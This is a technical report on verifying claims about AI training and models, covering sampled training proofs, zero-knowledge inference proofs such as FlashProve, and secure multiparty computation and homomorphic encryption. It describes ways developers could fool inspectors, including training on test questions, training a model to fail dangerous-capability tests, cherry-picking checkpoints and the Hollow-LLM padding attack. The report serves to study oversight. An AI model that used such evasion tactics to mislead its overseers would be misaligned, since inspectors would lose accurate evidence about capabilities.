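By a rough calculation, these systems are far from able to prove a frontier run. The model in the example has 40,500 times as many weights as VGG-11, so if Kaizen's proving time grew in proportion, one update on 16 examples would take about 422 days to prove. Each update in the example uses 16 million tokens. If each token took as long to prove as an image, the time would be a million times longer, or more than a million years.

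This estimate is only an illustration. An image classifier uses many of its weights repeatedly on each image, so a token probably takes less work to prove than an image. Developers could divide the proving among many machines, and newer methods may be faster. But even an improvement of several thousand times would leave centuries of work for one of the 1.15 million updates.

In 2025, Baker and colleagues similarly concluded that proofs of this kind require enormous amounts of computation and don't keep the architecture confidential. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, Baker's group estimated that proving a training run takes about 500,000 times as much computation as the training itself. At that rate, the example's cluster would need more than 90,000 years to prove its 67-day run. Many systems expose the architecture because their constraints follow the model layer by layer, and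 the inspector needs to know the constraints to check the proof.

### Committing during training and proving a sample

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues agree that these assessments are accurate for existing systems. They argue that the high overhead comes from proving everything in a finite field, and propose proving a sample of the GPU's actual arithmetic instead. Proving samples is an older idea. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes two earlier systems, zkMLaaS and VeriML, that prove only randomly chosen training iterations.

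The new protocol covers pre-training of dense models and works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that commits it to the data, the starting weights and a detailed specification. The specification lists every operation in a training step, including the number format and the order of additions. The inspector sees only its hash.
2. The inspector commits to a secret random seed that will later decide what to check.
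3. The inspector picks random examples from the committed data. The developer performs one update on them and proves it, which ties the specification to a program that runs on its GPUs.
4. During the run, the GPUs hash six intermediate results in each layer at every update. The hashes go into a chain.
5. Devices on the cables between servers separately hash the data that passes through them.
6. The inspector signs the last entry of the chain and then opens the seed. The seed selects the updates, layers and individual numbers to check.
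7. The developer reloads the weights for those updates, repeats the selected work on its own GPUs, and proves that the results match the hash chain and the recorded traffic.

The developer makes the proofs with a zero-knowledge virtual machine, a program that runs other programs and proves that it ran them correctly. The virtual machine takes the GPU's results as hints, checks them against the committed hashes, and tests whether the arithmetic is right, without repeating the training. The same public checking program works for any model and reads the specification as a secret input, so the inspector learns nothing about the architecture except the number of layers and the approximate scale.

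This keeps the weights on the developer's machines, which is a practical advantage over repeating segments in a neutral data center. The network devices do part of the neutral site's job, because a developer who faked a hash chain would also have to produce matching traffic on the cables. The devices use a secret key that the inspector doesn't have, so the inspector can't test guesses about the traffic against the hashes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave open what happens if the developer tampers with a device.

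### Checking the GPU's own rounding

Ordinary sumcheck fails on floating-point results because it requires two ways of calculating the same sum to give exactly the same answer, and rounding breaks that equality. So an honest developer's correct result would fail the test.

The protocol instead expresses the GPU's rounding rules as constraints. It splits each number into its sign, exponent and digits and checks every step of a multiplication and addition, which takes an estimated 90 constraints. Checking a whole training step of the 405-billion-weight model this way would take about 5.5×10^18 constraints, so the protocol tests only 4,605 randomly chosen entries in each matrix product and fewer in the attention calculation. This cuts the total to about 2.6×10^13.

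If at least 1% of the entries in a result are wrong, the probability of missing them all is about 10^−20. A developer who changed only a few entries would probably escape this test, although the recorded traffic may reveal the change if it affects data sent between servers.

### Proving that a run stayed under a limit

The protocol is particularly well suited to the claim about the size of the run, because each proof can carry a running total of FLOP and show that it remains below the committed limit. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues make this total public, so the developer in the example would reveal the exact figure that a rival could use to estimate the model's size.

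They also examine how a developer could understate its computation. If it used wider layers than declared, its weights would not fit the committed structure. Extra layers would break the chain of results from one layer to the next. The network devices count exchanges between servers, so they would reveal additional updates. If the developer trained on α times as much data as it committed to, Q random checks of the inputs would expose it with probability

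1 − α^−Q

The developer in the example declares 3.8×10^25 FLOP. To exceed 10^26 by adding data, it would have to use about 2.6 times as much data as it declared, and five checks would catch this 99% of the time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking a compute limit would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

Claims about the content of the data are harder to prove. The protocol can sample the committed data, run a public classifier on the samples and prove that the flagged share is below a threshold. This works for a claim such as "less than 1% of the text is about biology". It doesn't work for the exclusion list, because 100 million forbidden tokens would be only about 0.0006% of the training data, so a modest sample would miss them.

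### What they measured and what they estimate

| Quantity | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown from exactly repeatable training, 2,048-token passages | 1.6% | Measured with 7 billion weights on eight H100s |
| The same, 4,096-token passages | 3.9% | Measured |
| The same, 8,192-token passages | 8.2% | Measured |
| Slowdown from hashing intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% | Estimated for an improved program |
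| Total slowdown with 405 billion weights | about 2–10% | Estimated |
| Proof of one full update with 405 billion weights | 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs | Estimated |
| Proofs for a whole run | $326,000, or 0.33% of a $100 million budget | Estimated |
| Time until a deployable proof of concept | about 36 months | Estimated |

The measured slowdowns are for repeatable training. They are much lower than the 67% or more for RepOps because Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues fix the settings on one type of GPU, whereas RepOps makes different types of GPU produce identical results. The slowdown rises with passage length, and their tests stop at 8,192 tokens, far short of Meta's 128,000. They expect attention to cause most of the slowdown.

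Large runs also split individual layers across the GPUs in a server, which is called tensor parallelism. The measured slowdowns do not include its effect. In separate tests, the exchange it requires between GPUs was not repeatable for messages above 128 MB. The settings that made the exchange repeatable cut its speed by 64% or 89%. The researchers think a custom program could avoid most of this loss, but they have not built one.

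Their existing hashing program slows training by 1.6 to 3.3%, more than the improved version in the estimate. Adding 3.3% to the highest measured slowdown gives 11.5%, slightly above the stated range. This wouldn't undermine the proposal, but the 10% limit depends on programs that don't yet exist.

The proving time is less certain. The seven-hour figure assumes that each GPU can prove a million constraints per second and that each multiplication and addition takes 90 constraints. The researchers give a range of 50 to 150 constraints per multiplication and addition, and say the assumed GPU speed may be optimistic.

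The amount of checking affects the cost even more. The $326,000 estimate covers 10,000 checks of single operations, 600 checks of parts of an update and only ten full updates. The paper's reliability calculation, however, assumes 1,000 sampled updates, which would miss a run with 1% false updates only about four times in 100,000. The paper estimates that 500 to 1,000 full-update challenges would cost $7 million to $14 million, or 7 to 14% of the training budget. An inspector who wanted protection against any kind of cheating would therefore pay much more than 0.33% of that budget.

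The proposed overhead is about 100,000 times lower than Baker and colleagues' estimate, but it covers keeping a record of the training and proving selected parts, while their estimate is for proving the training itself. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call the result "detection-grade" and acknowledge that a single false update would usually go undetected. With 1,000 samples from the example's 1.15 million updates, the chance of catching it is below 0.1%.

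The riskiest part is the backward pass. Kaizen proved backward passes for 10 million weights, but in finite-field arithmetic. Nobody has proved one for a full language model in the GPU's own floating-point arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues set a target of a million weights for a first demonstration and say they may have to redesign the protocol if the demonstration fails.

### What the protocol leaves out

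The specification can't list in advance which weights a mixture-of-experts model will use for each token, so the developer would also have to commit to each choice and prove it correct. The computation needed for the proof would depend on the active weights, so such a model would take less computation to check than a dense one of the same total size. The researchers have yet to design this extension.

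For reinforcement learning, the developer would need to commit to the random numbers used to generate each of the model's answers, and prove both that the model produced the answer and how the answer was scored. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest starting with tasks where a fixed rule sets the score, such as whether a program passes its tests. If another model assigns the scores, the inspector also has to verify that model's training.

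The network devices monitor only the cables between servers, not the fast internal links that connect the eight GPUs in an H100 server. There is therefore no independent record of work that stays inside the server, which matters most when a layer is split among those GPUs. The researchers suggest using the GPUs' secure enclaves to hash the internal traffic, but say current enclaves lack the necessary speed and interface. This approach would also require trusting the chip maker again.

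Even between servers, an inspector needs to know which bytes on the cable correspond to which numbers in the model. Nvidia's communication software doesn't guarantee a stable format, so someone would have to modify the software or persuade Nvidia to support a stable format. The devices would also have to hash traffic at 400 gigabits per second or more. Training runs that span several data centers add links that different organizations control.

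Hardware faults would also cause proofs to fail. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of about one silent error per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. At those rates, the example run of 26 million GPU-hours would have about 260 to 2,600 errors. A developer could try to pass off deliberate changes as faults, and the researchers list telling the two apart as an open problem.

Storage limits how long the inspector can wait to choose its samples. Keeping the weights from the latest 100 updates takes 81 TB, but at six seconds per update this covers only ten minutes of the example run. The inspector would have to choose within that time, or the developer would have to recreate older weights exactly from saved checkpoints. The proposal treats missing evidence as a failed check, so a developer can't avoid failing a check by deleting the weights.

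### Proofs that tolerate rounding

A form of sumcheck that worked with rounded numbers would be faster than testing thousands of separate entries. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think it could reduce the main computation in their proofs by a factor of 10 to 100, which would shorten seven hours to between 4 and 42 minutes. Cryptographers have begun to work out the theory.

Simply allowing a small error in each check isn't safe, because a cheating developer could use the allowance in every round to make a large error look smaller until it passed the final check. Bitan and colleagues controlled this in a version of sumcheck presented at EUROCRYPT 2026. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extended their method to whole layered calculations, in which both the developer and the inspector round their numbers.

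Das and colleagues' method sets two limits on the error, which is the distance between the claimed result and the exact one. An honest developer always passes if the error is below the smaller limit. A result whose error exceeds the larger limit fails with high probability, whatever the developer does. To stop errors from shrinking unnoticed, the inspector draws its random values from points on a circle in the complex numbers, where the size of an error is easier to bound. The method works backwards from the input to decide how much error each check may allow. The precision it needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers in the calculation.

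This is a theoretical advance, but it would not by itself verify a training run. The proof shows that a result is close to the exact mathematical answer, but the hash chain commits the developer to the GPU's rounded numbers. An inspector would therefore have to accept a range of weights after each update, and the developer could use that freedom over a million updates, as with tolerance-based recomputation. Das and colleagues also note that some existing proof systems handle floating-point operations with exact internal arithmetic. Those systems could verify the GPU's own rounding, but they would have to become far more efficient to cover the matrix products of a large model.

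## Proving which model it is and how it scores

Nobody can yet prove a whole frontier training run, but some claims concern only the finished model. The developer in the example says that the model outside evaluators tested is the one the run produced. The inspector may also want to know how that model scores on a test of dangerous abilities. To prove such claims, the developer only has to prove what the model does with certain texts, and can skip the backward pass, the optimizer and the 1.15 million updates. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposes proving a private model's outputs over whole test sets, so that outsiders don't have to trust a developer's benchmark results.

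### Committing before the test

The proof is only useful if the two sides act in the right order. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, call the order "commit-then-challenge":

1. The inspector decides what to measure and which results count as a pass.
2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. The inspector chooses the test texts and sends them.
4. The developer runs the model on them and proves that the committed weights gave the stated result.
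5. The inspector checks the proof against the commitment and the texts.

If the inspector sent the texts before the commitment, the developer could train on them. A test of 1,000 questions with 1,024 tokens each has about a million tokens, which the cluster in the example can process in less than half a second. The developer could train on the test hundreds of times, commit to the resulting weights and produce a valid proof of a high score. If the test measured dangerous abilities, the developer could instead train the model to get those questions wrong.

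The commitment doesn't help if the developer can guess the questions. An inspector who uses a public benchmark has to assume the model saw it during training, so the questions should be new or come from a secret pool. The developer sees the questions when it runs the model, so the inspector needs new ones for the next model. An enclave avoids this problem because it can hide the questions from the developer.

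The inspector should also limit the number of commitments. Otherwise, a developer could commit to twenty checkpoints, test them all and present the best one. Even with fresh questions, a developer could train a model to fail at an entire subject before committing to that model. The proof of its low score would be valid, but the inspector would need other evidence to find out whether more training could restore the ability.

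### What "the same model" means

Modifying a model can make earlier test results worthless. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a workshop account published by the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that an auditor could use proof of which version is running to check whether outside evaluators tested that version. The parties first have to agree on what counts as the same model.

In the strictest sense, two models are the same if their files are identical. Comparing the files' hashes settles this, but it doesn't show which file is producing the answers. For that, the inspector needs an attestation from an enclave or a proof that the committed weights produced a given answer.

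Converting a model to lower precision produces a different file with a different hash. If the conversion follows a fixed rule, a trusted machine can repeat it and compare the hash of the result. A proof about the converted model's answers doesn't show that it came from the original model. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) describes a proof system for a whole-number version of a model and notes that the original 16-bit model plays no role in the proof.

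The two versions also behave differently. Solberg compared them on a standard collection of text. For Qwen2.5-32B, an openly available model with 32 billion weights, both versions ranked the same token highest at 86.3% of positions, and the whole-number version's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 8.3% higher. For two other models, the two versions' scores on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics differed by at most 1.7 percentage points. Two versions can therefore differ on many single words and still have nearly the same abilities, which probably matters more to an inspector testing for danger.

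The loosest meaning covers models that the developer has trained further. A hash shows that the weights have changed, but not whether the developer altered a few of them or trained a new model from scratch. To prove that one model descends from another, the developer has to prove the additional training steps, as VeriLoRA does for fine-tuning, or let the inspector repeat them. Descent doesn't guarantee similar abilities. A short fine-tuning run could stop a model from refusing dangerous requests, so the parties need to agree on how much additional training requires a new test.

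An inspector can compare models' behavior instead of relying on hashes or proofs. *TOPLOC* presents a method that condenses a model's internal values into a fingerprint of 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. In the paper's tests, the method caught every change of model, prompt or precision without false alarms. The checker needs the weights to recalculate the fingerprint, so in an inspection the comparison would have to take place in a neutral data center. Tests that look only at a model's answers require reference answers from the genuine model but not its weights. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, cites research in which such tests failed when a provider substituted another model for 20% or less of the answers.

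| Meaning | Hash | Proof of an answer | Comparison of behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical file | Settles it for the files hashed | Shows that the committed weights gave the answer | May miss small changes |
| Lower precision | Works only if a trusted machine repeats the conversion | Covers only the version in the commitment | Can detect the change, best with access to internal values |
| Fine-tuned descendant | Shows only that the files differ | Needs a further proof of the added training | Can show similarity but not descent |

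### FlashProve

The largest public demonstration of an identity proof is FlashProve, which Anthropic released on 2 November 2026. It proves that a committed model gave a particular reply, without revealing the weights. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) lists Anthropic's intended uses, which include letting outside evaluators confirm that the public receives the model they tested and helping regulators who want companies to serve only approved models.

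The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model from Meta with 400 billion weights, about 16 billion of them active for each token. They started from a 4-bit version that someone else had released and converted its calculations to whole numbers.

The developer first commits to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes. FlashProve expands them with an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy so that changing even one number alters a large part of the encoded data. A few random checks are then enough to expose a change. Each proof reveals some of the encoded data and uses up some of the random numbers that hide the weights. Solberg puts the limit at 688,127 batches of proofs, or about 16.5 million requests at 24 per batch, after which the developer must commit again. An inspection would never get close to this limit.

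For each request, the prover reprocesses the prompt and reply, loading the weights one group of layers at a time. One H100 is enough because the other layers stay in the server's main memory. By default, the proof shows that the committed model ranked a single token highest, given all the text before it. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply by a looser standard.

| Step | Reported figure |
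|---|---|
| Proving speed on one H100, batches of 24 | about 110 tokens per second |
| Proof for a request of 1,024 tokens | 18.78 MB |
| Time to check a proof on one processor thread | about 21 seconds |
| The same on 24 threads | about 17 seconds |
| GPU time compared with normal processing of the same text | about 72 times on average, 94 times at the heaviest load |

Batching requests makes each one much faster. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a different verification method that shares its name with Meta's model, reports 58.8 seconds for a single request and about nine seconds of GPU time per request in a batch of 24.

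Ticong explains in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic compared proving with the time a GPU needs to read a prompt. Writing an answer takes more GPU time per token than reading because the model produces one token after another, so proving would take a smaller multiple of normal processing time for a service that mostly writes long answers.

An inspector can accept a factor of 72 or 94 because a test covers little text. Multiple-choice questions suit FlashProve particularly well because each answer is a single token. Proving the answers to 1,000 questions of 1,024 tokens each would take one H100 about 2.6 hours. The proofs would fill 19 GB, and one processor thread could check them in about six hours. A test of this size would measure a score near 50% to within about three percentage points, 19 times out of 20.

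The developer in the example couldn't use the current version of FlashProve, which works only with mixture-of-experts models. The 405-billion-weight model uses 25 times as many weights per token as Llama 4 Maverick. If proving time grew in proportion, the same 1,000 questions would take one GPU about 65 hours, which is still affordable.

### Where FlashProve falls short

The 1,024-token limit rules out many tests that inspectors care about. Tests of hacking or laboratory skills often give a model a long task, and the record of one attempt can be many times longer than the limit.

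The whole-number arithmetic causes more trouble when the inspector wants to check the live service, because companies serve their models in floating-point arithmetic, and those answers differ from the ones that FlashProve can prove. Otherwise, the inspector could pick answers at random after the developer has delivered them and demand proofs. If 1% of answers came from another model, 300 proofs would give a 95% chance of catching at least one of them, by the formula used for sampling training segments, and would take one H100 about 47 minutes.

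In Anthropic's measurements, according to Solberg, the whole-number model and the 16-bit original preferred different tokens at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If the differences fell independently, a 100-token reply would match throughout less than once in 1,000 attempts. Ticong reports a direct test in which none of 192 replies from ordinary floating-point software matched the whole-number model at every position. An honest developer would therefore fail a strict check of its normal service almost every time. It could serve the whole-number model instead, but would have to accept any loss of quality. The looser standard allows some mismatches, but passing it supports a weaker conclusion. As Ticong notes, it doesn't establish how the provider produced the text.

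FlashProve also assumes that the model always picks its top-ranked token, but chat services usually choose at random among likely ones. Solberg adds that a provider could cut a reply short and FlashProve would accept it. Even a strict check of every token wouldn't show that the user received the whole answer.

The main weakness for secrecy is that the architecture is public, so a developer who regards the number and width of its layers as a trade secret would have to reveal them. Anthropic also warns that the time it takes to generate a proof could leak information about the weights, but did not address this in the current version.

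An inspector would also have to trust the software. The team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that the protocol accepts only true statements and hides the weights. This guarantee applies to a slow reference checker written in Lean. The fast checker, written in C++, gave the same result on every test proof but has no formal guarantee. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code describe the same system, so someone has to compare them by hand.

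Even a perfect proof refers only to a commitment, so the inspector has to know which model that commitment represents. A developer could commit to a harmless model and prove that every answer came from it. Ticong advises customers to get the commitment from a trusted party other than the provider. In an inspection, the commitment should come from the same record as the training run.

Song proposes avoiding the whole-number copy. FlashProve-Next, Song's prototype (not Anthropic's), commits to the weights that the company serves. While the model answers, the software records the inputs and outputs of its calculations. A proof then checks a random sample and accepts small differences that floating-point rounding can explain. In tests with five models, the rounding limits rejected none of about 1.8 million honest blocks of calculation.

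The method isn't ready for inspecting a large model. Proving one complete answer took 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with only 0.6 billion weights, and the entire process took about 100 times as long as producing the answer. The default settings would also let a provider skip just under half of the computation without detection. Song regards this as acceptable because switching to a cheaper model would change nearly all of the computation. An inspector worried about a careful opponent could demand stricter settings, but allowing at most 10% bad computation instead of 50% makes proving take about 6.6 times as much work.

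### How it compares with other systems

Speeds from different papers are hard to compare, because the models range from about a hundred million weights to hundreds of billions and some proofs cover much less than others.

| System | Model | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 16 billion active weights | about 110 tokens per second on one H100 |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick | 1,000 tokens in 14.3 hours |
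| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | 53 tokens per second on one H100 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one RTX PRO 6000 |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | about 174 tokens per minute |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 21.8 seconds per proof on a processor |

Only VerInf used the same model as FlashProve. Its figure comes from Anthropic's report, as quoted by Infobae, and would make FlashProve more than 5,000 times faster. Infobae gives neither VerInf's hardware nor its batch size, so the ratio is rough, but different hardware is unlikely to explain much of a gap that large. Attestable, a company, comes closest to FlashProve's speed, using the same type of GPU and a model with fewer total weights, but it has not published its code.

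DeepProve and zkGPT have both proved GPT-2 inferences, but their relative speed depends on how many tokens zkGPT's reported time covers. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun et al., 2025) reports under 25 seconds for a GPT-2 inference. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) converts the exact time of 21.8 seconds into 0.68 seconds per token, which implies about 32 tokens. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh et al., 2026) describes zkGPT as a partial implementation for a single token. DeepProve takes about 0.34 seconds per token and covers the whole reply, so it is either twice as fast as zkGPT or more than 60 times as fast. An inspector should not rely on either ratio, because Gailly and colleagues are describing a competitor and the two systems may have run on different machines.

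Sable offers some of what FlashProve lacks. Its proofs cover every token of a reply, the point where the reply ends, and the random choices among likely tokens, for texts of up to 16,384 tokens. However, Sable isn't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that proofs of this kind would reveal secret weights after about 20,000 uses, and recommends the current version only for models whose weights are already public. Adding secrecy while still supporting long texts remains to be done.

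### Proving a loss

An inspector who wants to know how well a model predicts text can ask for its loss, the score that training is meant to reduce. For each token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 per token, and a perfect model has a loss of zero.

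In zkLLMPoT, which Liang and colleagues published in October 2026, the developer proves the loss of a committed model on texts the inspector picks afterwards. The inspector sets a permitted range in advance and accepts if the proven loss falls inside it. The proof covers one forward pass, using sumcheck for the matrix products and lookup tables for the rest. The computation required therefore doesn't depend on how long the developer trained, unlike in Kaizen, where the developer has to prove every update.

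The inspector can replace the loss with another measure, such as the difference in loss between two groups of texts or a score for refusing harmful requests. This changes only the end of the calculation, which takes at most 1.5% of the proving time.

Loss is a useful test when a developer claims to have trained a model for a particular field. Liang and colleagues cite a case in which additional training on biomedical text cut the loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99 but raised it on the original mixture from 1.19 to 1.63. These differences are large enough to show up in the proof. Choosing the permitted range is harder because the inspector needs to know what loss to expect from a model with the claimed ability. Liang and colleagues say this takes separate calibration for each task.

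Liang and colleagues report that, for a text of 512 tokens on one A100, proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking takes less than half a second. These figures are estimates for a complete model. They timed the main operations separately, on made-up numbers with the dimensions of real models, and added up the results. They estimated the time for some operations from measurements at other sizes. They did not time a complete proof of a real model's loss, so the 131 seconds covers only the operations they included.

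Committing to the weights takes an additional 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights, or about half an hour for the largest model tested. At the same rate, the 405-billion-weight model in the example would need 14 to 16 hours, but only once, since later tests can reuse the commitment. Like FlashProve, zkLLMPoT works on a whole-number copy of the weights and requires the architecture to be public.

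### What the finished model leaves open

An inspector can't determine from a proof of identity or loss how much computation went into the weights. The developer in the example could save a checkpoint, submit it for testing and then secretly train for another 67 days. Every proof about the submitted checkpoint would be correct, but the total computation would have doubled to 7.6×10^25 FLOP.

A low loss doesn't reliably show how much computation a training run used, because developers can reach the same loss with less computation by using better data. An inspector could guess that an unusually capable model took a large run to train, but couldn't tell from the loss whether the run used more than 10^26 FLOP.

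The number of weights is also a poor guide to how much computation a model needs. Song describes the Hollow-LLM attack by Gong, Liu and Li, in which a provider commits to a model with a large public architecture but fills much of it with zeros or simple patterns. The proof that the answers came from the committed weights is still valid, even though the model needs far less computation than its size suggests. Someone could use this to exaggerate a model's size.

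Such proofs also can't settle the claim about the exclusion list. An inspector could ask for the model's loss on a listed book, and a surprisingly low value would suggest that the model had memorized it. But a high value wouldn't show that the developer had excluded the book, because one book is a tiny part of 15.6 trillion tokens, and the model may have trained on it once and memorized almost none of it. Liang and colleagues leave the training data out of their proof.

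To connect a test result to the training run, the inspector has to show that both concern the same weights. The training record ends with a commitment to the final weights, but FlashProve commits to a 4-bit, whole-number version of them in a different format. A neutral data center could load the recorded weights, check them against the hash chain, repeat the conversion and make the FlashProve commitment itself. It would release only that commitment, which the developer would have to use in every test. For a model the size of Llama 4 Maverick, the commitment would take the same 39 minutes, plus the time for the conversion.

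## Computing the check jointly on split or encrypted secrets

With FlashProve, the developer sees the test questions, which may themselves be dangerous, such as detailed questions about making a virus more contagious. An enclave can hide them, but only if both sides trust the chip maker. Two cryptographic methods can calculate with secrets from both sides without special hardware. In secure multiparty computation, the two sides split every secret number into random-looking parts, and their computers work on the parts together. In homomorphic encryption, one side encrypts its numbers and the other calculates with them without decrypting them.

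### Splitting a number

Suppose the developer has a weight of 7 and the inspector has an input of 5. They agree to use only the whole numbers from 0 to 99 and to drop any hundreds from a result. The developer splits 7 into two shares, 62 and 45, which add up to 107, or 7 without the hundred. It keeps 62 and sends 45 to the inspector. The inspector splits 5 into 91 and 14, keeps 14 and sends 91 to the developer. The inspector learns nothing about the weight from the 45, because the developer picked the split at random and any other weight could have produced the same share.

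Adding the two secrets takes no messages. Working modulo 100, the developer adds its shares (62 + 91 = 53) and the inspector does the same (45 + 14 = 59). The two results add up to 12, which is 7 + 5. The two sides can also multiply a secret by a number they both know, by each multiplying its own share. Real systems do this with whole numbers up to about 2^64 and store fractions in fixed-point form.

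### Multiplying with a prepared triple

Multiplying two secrets is harder because the product contains terms such as 62 × 14, and each side knows only one of the two numbers. The cryptographer Donald Beaver published a solution in 1991. Before the calculation starts, the two sides receive shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product, c. In this example, a is 20, b is 33, and c is 660, or 60 without the hundreds.

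| | Developer's share | Inspector's share | Secret value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight x | 62 | 45 | 7 |
| Input y | 91 | 14 | 5 |
| a | 81 | 39 | 20 |
| b | 50 | 83 | 33 |
| c | 72 | 88 | 60 |

1. Each side subtracts its share of a from its share of x. The developer gets 81 and the inspector gets 6. They exchange these results and add them, which gives 87. This is x − a, or −13 with a hundred added.
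2. They do the same with y and b. Their results are 41 and 31, which add up to 72.
3. Each side uses its own shares to calculate c + 87 × b + 72 × a. The developer also adds 87 × 72.
4. The developer now has 18 and the inspector has 17. These are shares of 35, which is 7 × 5.

The inspector has seen that x − a is 87 but learns nothing about the weight from this, because nobody knows a. The two sides can use each random number to hide only one secret. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) explains that reusing a random number would reveal the difference between the secrets. For example, if someone hid 7 and 12 by adding 40 to both, everyone would see 47 and 52 and know that the secrets differ by 5.

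A third party can generate the triples quickly, but it must not reveal them to either side. The developer and inspector can instead generate them together using homomorphic encryption, which takes longer.

The same method multiplies whole matrices, using a triple of random matrices. For the model in the example, the developer and inspector open a masked copy of all 405 billion weights. At 64 bits per weight, the copy is 3.24 TB, which a 400-gigabit link can carry in about 65 seconds. They need to open it only once, because they can reuse it for every question as long as they mask each question with new random numbers.

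### Why most of the time goes on waiting

A language model also uses functions that are not sums or products. Its activation function, for example, turns strongly negative numbers into zero and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged. A computer with one share can't tell which case applies, since 62 could be a share of any number.

*PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) handles this by having the computers jointly compare the secret number with −4, −1.95 and 3. The result is 0 below −4, the number itself above 3, and the value of one of two short polynomials in between. The error is always less than 0.015. Softmax takes more work because the computers have to find the largest score, approximate an exponential by squaring a number five times, and divide. They also have to round after every fixed-point multiplication, which again requires messages.

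There are two common ways to compare secret numbers. The computers can convert their shares into shares of individual binary digits and work through the digits, sending messages to each other. Alternatively, they can use function secret sharing, in which a dealer creates two keys before the calculation for a question such as "is this number below 3?" Each computer applies its key to a masked copy of the number and gets a share of the answer. This reduces the messages sent during the calculation, but the keys are large and work only once. In *Beyond Latency* (Huang, Maeng and Suh, 2026), the keys for 25,600 small pictures took up about 3.8 TB, although the model being tested had only 270,000 weights.

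Each layer of a model needs the results of the one before, so the computers can't send all their messages at once and spend much of their time waiting for replies. *Private Vertical Federated Inference for Time-Series* (2026) shows this with a fraud-detection system that sends at most 19 MB. The joint calculation took about 60% of the running time when a message and its reply took 1 millisecond, and about 95% when they took 40 milliseconds.

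Secure multiparty computation adds time beyond network delays. *Federated Inference* (2026) timed a very small neural network in CrypTen, an open-source library for this kind of computation, without any real network traffic. One calculation took 72 milliseconds with two parties and 158 with four.

### Calculating with encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption avoids nearly all of these messages. The inspector encrypts its questions and sends them to the developer, whose computer runs the model on them and returns encrypted answers. Only the inspector can decrypt the answers, and the weights never leave the developer's machine.

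A toy version, far too simple to be secure, shows how this is possible. The inspector's secret key is 1,009. To encrypt a digit, the inspector adds a random multiple of 10, called noise, and a random multiple of the key:

- 3 becomes 3 + 20 + 5 × 1,009 = 5,068
- 2 becomes 2 + 10 + 7 × 1,009 = 7,075

To decrypt a number, the inspector divides it by the key and keeps the last digit of the remainder. Dividing 5,068 by 1,009 leaves a remainder of 23, so the decrypted digit is 3.

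The developer doesn't know the key but can still add and multiply the two encrypted numbers. The sum is 12,143, which leaves a remainder of 35 when divided by the key, so the inspector reads the last digit, 5. The product is 35,856,100, which leaves 276, so the inspector reads 6. Both answers are right. But if the developer multiplies by 7,075 again, the inspector reads 5 when the answer should be 2, the last digit of 3 × 2 × 2 = 12. The noise grew from 23 to 276 and then to 3,312, which is larger than the key, so the remainder no longer ends in the right digit.

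The developer therefore has to refresh the encrypted numbers before the noise gets too large, a step known as bootstrapping. The inspector gives the developer an encrypted copy of the key. The developer uses this encrypted key to run the decryption formula on the encrypted number. The result is a new encryption of the same number, whose only noise comes from running the formula. Bootstrapping is slow, and Huang and colleagues cite several studies in which it takes up most of the running time.

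The scheme that Huang and colleagues tested can only add and multiply, so developers have to replace other functions with polynomials. The software they used for language models also replaces the search for the largest score in softmax with a fixed number, because an exact search would need too many refresh steps. In earlier tests, these changes lowered the accuracy of BERT-Base, a language model with 110 million weights, by 0.2 to 0.4%.

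Encrypted numbers can also be thousands of times larger than the originals. One layer of BERT-Base would need about 112 GB of GPU memory. Huang and colleagues didn't have a GPU that large, so they estimated the time for that layer from a smaller one.

### Measured speeds

Huang and colleagues compared the methods on the same hardware, using BERT-Base and a 128-token text. They measured the calculations and the number of messages, then worked out the delays for different networks. The table assumes a 1 GB per second connection.

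| Method | Reply takes 0.02 milliseconds | Reply takes 70 milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Two parties, conversion to binary digits | 9.1 seconds | 187 seconds |
| Two parties, function secret sharing, keys ready | 2.3 seconds | 34 seconds |
| Two parties, function secret sharing, including the keys | 24 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Homomorphic encryption (estimated) | 149 seconds | 149 seconds |

A GPU needs roughly a millisecond to run BERT-Base on such a text in the ordinary way, so even the fastest result is thousands of times slower. A faster connection doesn't help much over long distances. With binary digits and a 70-millisecond delay, raising the speed from 1 to 50 GB per second cut the time only from 187 to 183 seconds. Processing many texts together helps much more, because they share the same waiting time. On the faster connection, the two computers handled 51 times as many texts per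 second when they worked on 128 at once.

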